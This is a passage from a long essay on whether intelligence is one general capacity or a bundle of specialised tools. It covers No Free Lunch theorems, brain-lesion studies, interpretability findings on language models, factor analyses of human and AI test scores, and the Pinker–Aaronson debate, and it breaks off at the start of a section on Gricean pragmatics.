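| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each learner is right on two of the four problems. A cleverer learner or more computing power would not improve this score, because the value at A carries no information about the value at B. After a learner has seen A, two problems remain possible, and any prediction about B fits exactly one of them.

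The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to familiar scientific methods. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same set of learning programs. The first tests each program on held-back data and uses the one that did best. The second runs the same tests but uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well as the first.

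Nobody would hire the second scientist, because nobody expects to meet all possible problems equally often. Wolpert stresses that weighting all problems equally is a mathematical tool and does not describe the world. Suppose that in 90 per cent of the problems we meet, A and B have the same value. Then guessing "same" is right 90 per cent of the time and guessing "opposite" only 10 per cent. The theorem rules out a learner that is best everywhere, but it allows one that does well on nearly every problem anyone will face and badly on problems that hardly ever come up.

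Mathematicians have worked out exactly when the no-free-lunch theorem holds for search problems, such as finding the highest point in a landscape. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, explains that all search methods perform equally well on average across a finite set of equally likely problems only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that if the set contains a landscape, it also contains every landscape made by shuffling the heights among the locations. Unlike real mountain ranges, most shuffled ones would have summits next to valley floors and no slopes to climb. Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets of problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

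A general learner needs the real world to have structure that very different problems share. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real problems share the property of having short descriptions. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, yet real datasets compress heavily. To test whether neural networks take advantage of this, they took networks designed for images and gave them tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged to look like pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still fitted the correct labels more easily than random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences that simple formulas produce, and so did networks of the same type before any training.

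These experiments show that a preference that helps with photographs can also help with timetables, though not that a network designed for images is the best tool for predicting airline delays. The history of the field also suggests that one method can work for many kinds of data. Researchers once used a different method for each kind, but now use the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, for text, images, speech and much else.

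Wolpert would reply that we can know the world has some structure without knowing which learner suits it. We have to assume that future problems will resemble past ones, an assumption behind induction that David Hume questioned in the eighteenth century. But the bundle view needs the same assumption. A module for choosing food works only if today's food resembles the food that shaped the module.

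The theorem also allows for a combination of the two pictures. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard learning algorithms take as input both the data and a "model", which is a set of assumptions about what kind of pattern to look for. The algorithm stays the same while the assumptions change with the problem. One can justify the algorithm by showing that it does as well as possible given whatever assumptions it receives. This resembles Samuels's suggestion that a few general problem-solvers might draw on a library of specialised knowledge.

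### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 this mathematics came up in a public argument. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. People think of themselves as general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he thinks humans play terribly because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

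The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepted the lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that in practice any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. He still argued that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains and large AI models both come close to being Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

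The argument from Turing machines is weaker than it looks. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, but nobody would call it intelligent for that, because it cannot find the right program for a new task by itself. Unlimited time would not overcome the limit set by the no-free-lunch theorem, as the two-point example shows, and unlimited data would do so only by showing the learner the answers in advance.

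Hassabis's point about chess and aircraft is much better. Human evolution did not select for skill at designing jet engines, so whatever lets people design them must be useful well beyond the problems it evolved to solve. LeCun could answer that a list of human achievements will always make humans look general, because it leaves out everything human minds cannot conceive of. That is true, but it only counts against the idea that there is nothing people cannot learn. A theory of the mind still has to explain how the same kind of brain learns subjects as different as chess, physics, medicine and engineering.

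LeCun's chess example does not settle this either. A chess program beats Carlsen because it is better at that one task, and this could be true even if Carlsen plays chess using a general capacity. The two men agree that no finite mind is good at everything, but neither offered evidence about whether people's abilities come from one mechanism or many.

### Adaptability as the goal

LeCun set out his position more fully in February 2026, as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of general intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills, so they would not have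 to test an endless list of skills one by one.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument against generality is that resources are limited. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each shrinks to nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded because it was designed and trained for that problem. LeCun makes the same point about protein models in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be done by separate AI systems.

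But a system needs to divide its energy in this way only if learning one task doesn't help with another. When tasks have something in common, practising one partly trains the system for the others. Dhar and colleagues derive a bound on how far performance on new data can fall short, and find that training on *n* related tasks shrinks it by a factor of about √*n*. With a hundred tasks, the bound is about a tenth as large. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but warn of "negative transfer", where tasks compete for space in the network and training on one worsens performance on another. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, so we can't use the resource argument to predict how specialised the best system will be.

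Their measure also needs a way to weight tasks. A system might adapt quickly to new languages but slowly to new sports, so giving it one score requires deciding how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues count only useful tasks, using usefulness where Legg and Hutter's formula uses simplicity, but they don't define "useful".

The proposal is also more compatible with the general view than its title suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptable systems to use "world models", internal models that predict the consequences of actions and so make planning possible, and they say that specialising in many different tasks requires generic knowledge. A mechanism that can become good at chess, translation or chemistry is general in the causal sense, even though each resulting skill is specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues expect several different systems to share this work, so the mechanism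 need not be a single system.

### A brain network for difficult tasks

The best candidate for a general mechanism in the human brain is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan, who named it, thinks it divides complicated activity into steps and brings together the information and operations each step requires. While the host is making the sauce, the network would keep attention on the recipe rather than the seating plan. It would shift attention to the seating plan when the guests arrive.

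Several findings fit this account. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that activity in these regions increases as people receive new instructions for a task. In the corresponding regions of monkeys' brains, individual neurons change what they respond to from one step of a task to the next. Patients with major frontal damage sometimes show "goal neglect", in which they understand a rule but fail to act on it. A milder version occurs in healthy people. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, the errors associated with low fluid intelligence increase with the number of rules in a task, and even rules that people know are irrelevant at the moment can cause mistakes with the relevant ones.

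Brain activity alone cannot show that a region is necessary, so Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. They compared each patient's fluid intelligence with an estimate of what it had been before the damage. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand regions had lost more fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not predict a loss. In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan and others distinguished damage to these regions from damage to the nearby language areas. Damage to the multiple-demand regions again predicted lower fluid intelligence, whereas damage to the language areas predicted difficulty producing words.

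*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, a larger study, reached a different result. It compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people, using a well-known test in which participants complete a pattern of shapes. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, especially those with damage on the right. How much of the multiple-demand network was damaged made no difference. Earlier studies of brain damage had linked fluid intelligence to other parts of the brain, including the left frontal pole and the fibres that connect distant regions. Differences in the tests and kinds of patient may explain some of the conflict, but the location of the network that supports fluid intelligence remains uncertain.

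The general view could still hold if the general procedure depended on a different part of the brain. Supporting it requires evidence that the same damage harms performance on many different tasks, not just one kind of puzzle. María Roca, Duncan and colleagues (2010) addressed this more directly by giving patients with frontal damage a range of tests. On some, including a test of sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing, the patients did no worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence, so a general loss could explain their difficulties. A general loss could not explain their difficulties on other tests, which included dividing time between several jobs in an imaginary hotel, explaining proverbs and noticing tactless remarks. The host's dinner would involve at least two of these skills.

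The multiple-demand network could be general and still be only part of what a person needs to do a task. On Duncan's account, it selects and combines what other regions supply, so someone with an intact network and damaged language areas may reason well but be unable to follow a recipe. A general mechanism like this depends on specialised ones. It could also explain how the brain selects which tool to use, which massive modularity leaves unexplained.

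### What training builds inside a language model

Unlike with brains, researchers know that a single general procedure produced nearly everything a language model can do, and they can inspect and change any part of the model. If a general procedure always built general mechanisms, we should find them in language models.

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a model uses a general procedure, because children learn one at school. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues investigated how several language models of the time did simple sums. They found that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics", a large number of neurons that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than on the school method or a memorised list of answers. One neuron might become active when the answer lay in a certain range and make all the answers in that range more likely. Another might do the same for answers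 that left a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron was a poor guide alone, but together they usually produced the right answer, so within this single subject the models worked much like a bundle of specialised tools.

Later work complicated this account but did not overturn it. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models of similar size represented numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and could add two numbers by combining their angles, the way you add hours on a clock face. This is more like a single method, though not the one schools teach.

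Also in 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from components that were easier to interpret, followed how these influenced one another, and tested the results by suppressing or strengthening components in the original model. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

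The component for adding 6 and 9 was also active in tasks on other subjects, such as working out the year a journal published a particular volume, where the text didn't mention addition. The researchers found broader sharing when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Across the three languages, the model used many of the same components for the idea of smallness and for the idea of an opposite, along with separate ones for each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its components between languages that a smaller model did. These examples come from a selective sample, because the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

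Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used Fedorenko's method for locating language areas in the brain to find language units in 18 language models, then switched those units off. The models became much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm. The researchers also looked for units that specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people, and found them in only some of the models. Models trained in broadly the same way therefore do not always develop the same specialised units.

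Engineers sometimes build a division of labour into a model. In a "mixture of experts", the network contains many blocks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues treat such models as evidence that even apparently general systems do best by specialising internally. But the experts need not specialise in recognisable subjects. In 2024, the French company Mistral found that its Mixtral model sent papers on biology and on philosophy to much the same experts. The router's choices seemed to depend more on form, such as the indentation in computer code.

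Some mechanisms that training produces work on any subject matter. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it last time. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head will predict "Okafor". It does the same for chemical formulas and for random strings that the model has never seen. The researchers showed that these heads were responsible for much of small models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but the evidence for large models was mostly indirect. The operation is simple, but because it works on any content, it is closer to what the general view describes than anything in the arithmetic experiments.

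### A general learner with specialised results

The general view may therefore be right about how a system learns, and the bundle view about what it has learned. Reading is an example in humans. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a module for reading it, but people who learn to read develop a small region at the back of the left hemisphere that responds especially to written words. Damage there can leave someone able to write a sentence but unable to read it back. If we didn't know how recent writing is, the region would look like an excellent candidate for an inborn reading module.

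So a specialised part in an adult brain is poor evidence that the part evolved to be specialised. Patients such as R.M. can show that two abilities are separate in adults, but not whether evolution or a lifetime of learning separated them.

Even once the levels are distinguished, people can still disagree about how much the finished tools have in common. An experiment by Laura Driscoll and colleagues (2024) suggests a way to find out. They trained a single small network on 15 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction and then pointing towards it or away from it. The network developed reusable parts. For instance, it used the same mechanism in every task that required it to remember a direction. When the researchers disabled the group of units that made up one part, the network failed at the tasks that needed that part but could still do the others.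 Each part was more general than any one task but more specialised than the whole set, which neither picture of intelligence had predicted.

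## Why scores on different tests rise and fall together

Psychologists can't switch off parts of people's brains to find what different abilities share, as Driscoll and her colleagues did with a small network. For more than a century, their main evidence has instead been the pattern of scores when many people take many tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. Every pair of rankings correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and pitch. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other.

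The finding has held up well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of mental tests. Even tests of inferring other people's mental states correlate somewhat with the rest. Researchers have reported similar patterns in orangutans, dogs and deer. The result also depends little on who wrote the tests. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Researchers disagree about what produces the pattern.

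### Spearman's single factor

Spearman thought that one quantity, *g*, contributes to every score. In his model, a person's score on any test has two parts:

score = loading × *g* + a part specific to the test

Scores and *g* are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 1. The loading is the test's correlation with *g*. The specific part covers luck and any skill that only this test requires, and it is unrelated to the specific part of every other test.

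Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a test of remembering digits 0.6, and that only *g* connects the tests. People who are one standard deviation above average in *g* will on average score 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary and 0.7 above it in arithmetic. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and digits, and 0.42 for arithmetic and digits. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test that *g* accounts for, here 64, 49 and 36 per cent. The average is about 50 per cent, which is similar to a real set of tests.

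Refuting the model takes at least four tests, because most sets of three positive correlations will fit some set of loadings. If we add a drawing test with a loading of 0.5, we can split the four tests into two pairs in three ways. Under the model, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives the same answer for every split: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Real scores come fairly close to this pattern, but similar tests, such as two verbal ones, consistently correlate more strongly than the model predicts. Most psychologists who accept *g* therefore place several broad abilities, such as verbal knowledge and reasoning, between it and the individual tests.

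### The same numbers without a general capacity

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that scores could fit Spearman's pattern even if *g* did not exist. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, independent abilities, so that people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random selection of these abilities, and a person's score is the sum of their levels of the selected abilities. The vocabulary test uses 6,400, the arithmetic test 4,900 and the digit test 3,600.

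By chance, vocabulary should draw on 64 per cent of the abilities used in arithmetic, so the two tests should share 3,136 abilities. The correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136 / 5,600, which is 0.56. In general, if two tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of all the abilities, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂).

| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: √(p₁ × p₂) |
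|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and digits | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and digits | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

Thomson's model also passes the four-test check, and it contains something that behaves like *g*. The sum of a person's 10,000 abilities correlates 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic and 0.6 with digits, exactly matching Spearman's loadings. But this sum only summarises the abilities, as a stock market index summarises share prices, and has no effect of its own. On this account, a test has a high loading because it draws on many abilities. That may be why arithmetic problems, which require reading, memory and calculation, are among the better indicators of *g* in people.

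This explanation doesn't work for every version of the bundle view. The model gives a correlation of 0.56 only because vocabulary and arithmetic share most of their ingredients. If each test drew on a separate tool that shared no ingredients with the others, as it might in a mind with one device for detecting cheats and another for detecting predators, the correlations would be zero. A defender of separate tools has to add some outside influence that improves or harms all of them together, such as nutrition, the general health of the brain or, as with spelling and swimming, better schools.

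### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A child who knows more words can follow the arithmetic lesson better, and a child who reasons well can guess what new words mean.

In their model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, set by genes and surroundings, and also gets a push from the other abilities. With only two abilities, growth stops when

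vocabulary = its own limit + *m* × arithmetic

arithmetic = its own limit + *m* × vocabulary

where *m* is the strength of the help. If the two limits are independent and vary equally from child to child, the correlation between the finished abilities works out as 2*m* / (1 + *m*²). Without any help it is zero, but when *m* is only 0.3 it is already 0.55. So a modest amount of help during childhood could produce about the same correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic as Spearman's *g* or Thomson's 3,136 shared abilities.

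### Shared bottlenecks

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's view. They proposed that most tests draw on both skills specific to words, numbers or shapes and executive processes, such as keeping the question in mind and ignoring distractions. Different tests use different but overlapping mixtures of executive processes, and many of these processes probably depend on the multiple-demand network.

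Thomson's model adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Kovacs and Conway think executive processes work more like bottlenecks. Someone who loses track of a puzzle halfway through will fail it however good they are with shapes. If they are right, correlations between tests should be stronger among people with weak executive processes, because the same bottleneck limits all their scores. Scores should depend more on specific skills among people whose executive processes are strong.

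Kovacs and Conway reject Spearman's explanation and treat *g* as a summary of the scores, not a real capacity. In their theory, a small set of executive processes limits performance on nearly everything. These processes would fit the general view well, because that view allows for a few shared capacities instead of one, so the theory keeps much of what attracts people to Spearman's explanation.

### What could separate the four explanations

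Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which of the four explanations is right, because all four can produce the same correlations. But the explanations make different predictions about children, training and people of different ability.

If mutualism is the whole explanation, the correlations should be weak in small children and strengthen with age. Gilles Gignac tested this in 2014 with data from standard intelligence tests and found that the general factor was about equally strong from the age of two and a half to ninety. This counts against mutualism, unless abilities mostly strengthen each other before the age of two. But Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) followed several hundred people aged 14 to 25 and found that those who started with better vocabularies improved faster at reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this directly, and a fixed *g* does not. The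 simplest reading is that abilities strengthen each other, but something else makes them correlate in the first place.

Training is a more direct test, since anything that raised *g* should raise scores on every test in proportion to that test's *g* loading. Schooling raises IQ scores, but apparently not by raising *g*. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took several more around the age of 70. Those with more schooling did better than their childhood scores predicted, and a model in which schooling improved particular skills fitted the results better than one in which it improved *g*. People who train their working memory get better at tasks like the ones they practised, but show little or no gain in fluid intelligence compared with people who spent the time on another activity. If the training strengthens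 executive processes, this counts against process overlap theory as well as *g*, but the training may only teach people tricks for the tasks they practised.

The bottleneck prediction has done better. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that tests correlated about twice as strongly among people with low IQs as among those with high ones. Later studies have generally found a weaker effect in the same direction. Spearman's basic model doesn't predict this, because its loadings are the same for everyone. The results from frontal patients in the study by Roca, Duncan and colleagues also fit an account with several shared processes, since a general loss explained the patients' difficulties on some tests but not on others. Overall, the evidence from people is hard to reconcile with wholly separate tools, and it slightly favours several widely shared processes over a single one.

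### A general factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac took scores for 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and discarded models that were too alike, since many open models are slightly modified copies of others. This left 591 models, with scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

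The correlations were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, more than it usually does in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities under the general factor, as psychologists do in people, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. The test with the highest loading, 0.96, mixed algebra and statistics.

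The factor is this strong partly because of the tests used. Some had thousands of questions, which makes scores very reliable, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac included only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. The 12 tests were also more alike than those in a good battery of human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate only about 0.55 to 0.60 with one another, so the similarity of the tests probably doesn't fully explain the strong factor.

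A newer and more varied sample gave an even stronger factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

Krakauer's sample is much smaller, but he did check how much of the pattern comes from newer models being better at everything. Among 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the largest component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. After he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, all ten correlations were still positive and the largest component still accounted for 77 per cent, so progress over time explains only part of the pattern.

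His other figures need more caution. In one passage he attributes the 28 positive correlations to six tests, but six tests make only 15 pairs, and the 28 come from a different set of eight tests. He gives 0.42 as the lowest correlation among the eight. Among the six, the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was 0.04. Both figures can be right, but a correlation of 0.04, though positive, means that scores on the two tests were practically unrelated. Only nine models had taken all six tests.

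The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper is a drop in the share of the largest component, from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent among those from the following six months. He thinks developers had all been following the same approach and then began to specialise. Each figure comes from seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change. The share could also fall without specialisation, because when the best models approach full marks on a test, the remaining differences between them are small and partly noise. A later drop to 64 per cent, on four tests, comes from just four models. Krakauer checked for a second factor by shuffling the scores thousands of times to see how large a factor chance alone would produce, and no second factor exceeded that level.

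He also reports that most of the correlations left after removing the general factor are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the five tests count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its results. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero will have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever they measure. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), which suggests two clusters of skills, though 19 models is a small sample for finding them.

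### Size, data and the choice of tests

The most obvious candidate for a common cause is the network's size, meaning how many adjustable numbers it has. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor. The gains were steepest up to about ten billion adjustable numbers and more gradual after that.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning problems. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation. A second analysis included each model's size and allowed for scores flattening out near the top and bottom of a test. It produced three factors instead, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

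This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correction for flattening split the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference. Kearns also ran a version that corrected for the flattening but left size out, and its three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent. All three factors also rise with size, so they are probably correlated with one another, and a broader factor could sit above them.

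A simpler calculation in the thesis is more useful. The average correlation between the sets of problems was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each network's size. A few pairs then had slightly negative correlations. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the average among human tests. Companies that can afford larger networks can usually also afford more text, better text and more skilled engineers, and Kearns's figures don't remove the effects of those.

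Krakauer suggests that shared training data may be another cause, since most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. But overlap alone can't explain the correlations, because they come from differences between models, and learning from the same text in the same way would not make some models better than others. Differences in the amount and quality of data could explain them, because a model with more good text would improve in both history and chemistry. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a developer who works hard to raise scores on ten of them will produce a model that does well on all ten.

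All these causes fit either view of intelligence. A larger network trained on more data might develop a better general mechanism, or it might have room for more specialised ones, like the many crude rules that models combine to do arithmetic.

AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, at least among the tests that developers usually report, so the choice of test matters less than one might expect. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. It uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of "general capability". But it also warns that differences in release date inflate the correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period and have few models in common.

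### Where the pattern breaks down

Even with a general factor, a model can be unexpectedly weak in some areas. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second component of borderline significance. Models that score high on it are good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

Haznitrama and colleagues found larger gaps when they gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use with patients. One was Raven's matrices, a classic measure of *g* in people, in which the participant works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average scores on standard benchmarks. The models generally did better when the grids used letters and symbols instead of pictures. People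 did better with pictures, averaging 81 per cent on them in an earlier study and about 44 per cent on the symbols in a trial with nine participants.

In another test, people and models had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that could no longer contain one. People found it hard mainly because they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and they made almost no mistakes when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, even though the description added no information.

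Ten models are too few for precise correlations, and newer models may read pictures better. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that the average score across all their tests correlated strongly (0.86) with the standard benchmarks. Still, the low correlation for Raven's shows that a test score doesn't mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. A high Raven's score predicts a wide range of abilities in a person because of how human abilities happen to be connected, and a machine's abilities may be connected differently.

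The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) concludes that if AI abilities don't lie along a single line, a very capable system may fail at something that looks obvious, and the failure alone won't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't guarantee ability at anything else.

### Pinker and Aaronson on *g* and AI

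Most of these results came after a public argument about whether *g* has anything to do with machines. In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange about whether larger language models were a step towards general intelligence. Pinker called general intelligence a meaningless concept. He accepted *g* as a measure of differences between people, but compared it to horsepower, a useful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He therefore expected the future to bring "just better and better gadgets".

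Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Pinker answered that Einstein was no genius about world politics, and that a thousandfold increase in speed achieves little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially and faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Aaronson replied that the simulation would have Einstein's talent for picking out promising theories even at normal speed. Aaronson was right, though Pinker's point about experiments still holds for most sciences.

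Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin then raised a different objection, which he summarises in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* She pointed out that Pinker himself defends *g* as statistically valid, and that *g* correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. If *g* measures something real, why shouldn't there be much more of it than any human has?

Pinker replied that *g* is "completely irrelevant to AI". He argued that it describes differences among people within the narrow human range, like an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good shots, but this doesn't explain how bodies work, and imagining a "superathlete" won't help anyone build one. He also said that it made no sense to ask for GPT-3's IQ, and that if superintelligence meant an enormous IQ, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs could already recall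 strings of digits far better than people.

Aaronson's reply hardly mentioned *g*. He argued that there is little reason to think the human brain is near the limit of what is physically possible, because the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy have limited its size, and evolution did not design it for algebraic number theory. In the comments he imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one machine should play music, send letters and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right that each of these was hard, but wrong to conclude that no single device could do them all.

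Pinker's horsepower comparison has held up well. The general factor in AI scores means that some models do better than others on most tests, and its likely causes, such as model size and the amount of training, are resources rather than ways of thinking. His example of the 1970s programs is also good, because it illustrates the same point as the Raven's result. The ability to recall digits predicts other abilities in people, but it did not in those programs.

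Researchers can now partly answer his question about the IQ of GPT-3. They can place a model on a general scale relative to other models, which is all an IQ score does for people. But they can't convert one scale into the other unless scores on different tests correlate in the same way for models and people, and so far the scores don't.

Constantin's suggestion has held up better than Pinker expected. Engineers can increase horsepower, and a more powerful engine helps a car whatever it is carrying. Similarly, developers have made models larger and trained them more, and scores on very different tests have risen together, far beyond the range of the models that existed in 2022. But this shared rise doesn't provide a consistent scale for measuring future progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the intervals on Epoch AI's index, like those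 on the IQ scale, depend on the assumptions of the statistical model that produced it. A ten-point rise need not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

The prediction of better and better gadgets has fared worst. Pinker observed in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or to write an article or legal brief, except to show what it could do. People now use a single language model for all three, and for programming. Some of the tasks he had in mind, such as driving, still mostly rely on purpose-built systems. One model's success at so many other tasks shows breadth, although the model could still consist of many gadgets that one training procedure built together.

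Aaronson's argument does not require test scores to correlate or tasks to share a mechanism. If human brains are far from the physical limit, machines could still exceed people at every important task.

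## How minds work out what a speaker means

A dinner host asks a friend to keep everyone's glass full. The host just wants to make sure nobody has to sit with an empty glass and ask for more. A friend who took the request literally would top up each glass after every sip and keep pouring wine for the guest who has to drive home. Most people would understand what the host meant without noticing that they had worked anything out, even though the request mentions neither driving nor asking.

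### From words to purposes

The philosopher Paul Grice treated talking as a kind of purposeful, rational action. On his account, listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating and infer from the words what the speaker means to get across. Cooperative speakers follow maxims of telling the truth, staying relevant, speaking clearly and giving as much information as the occasion requires. If a teacher says "some of the students passed", listeners infer that some failed, because a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. Grice called this an implicature. The words themselves don't rule out that everyone passed, so the teacher can add "in fact, all of them did" without self-contradiction.

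Grice's maxims are hard to state exactly. Goodman and Frank point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that the maxims predict which interpretation a listener will favour but not how strongly. Grice's broader idea, that speech is rational action, has been easier to express mathematically because psychologists already had a way to model how people understand actions.

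Planning starts with a goal and finds an action that serves it. Inverse planning starts with an action and looks for the goal that would make it sensible. The observer considers each goal the person might have, asks how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, and allows for how common the goal is:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

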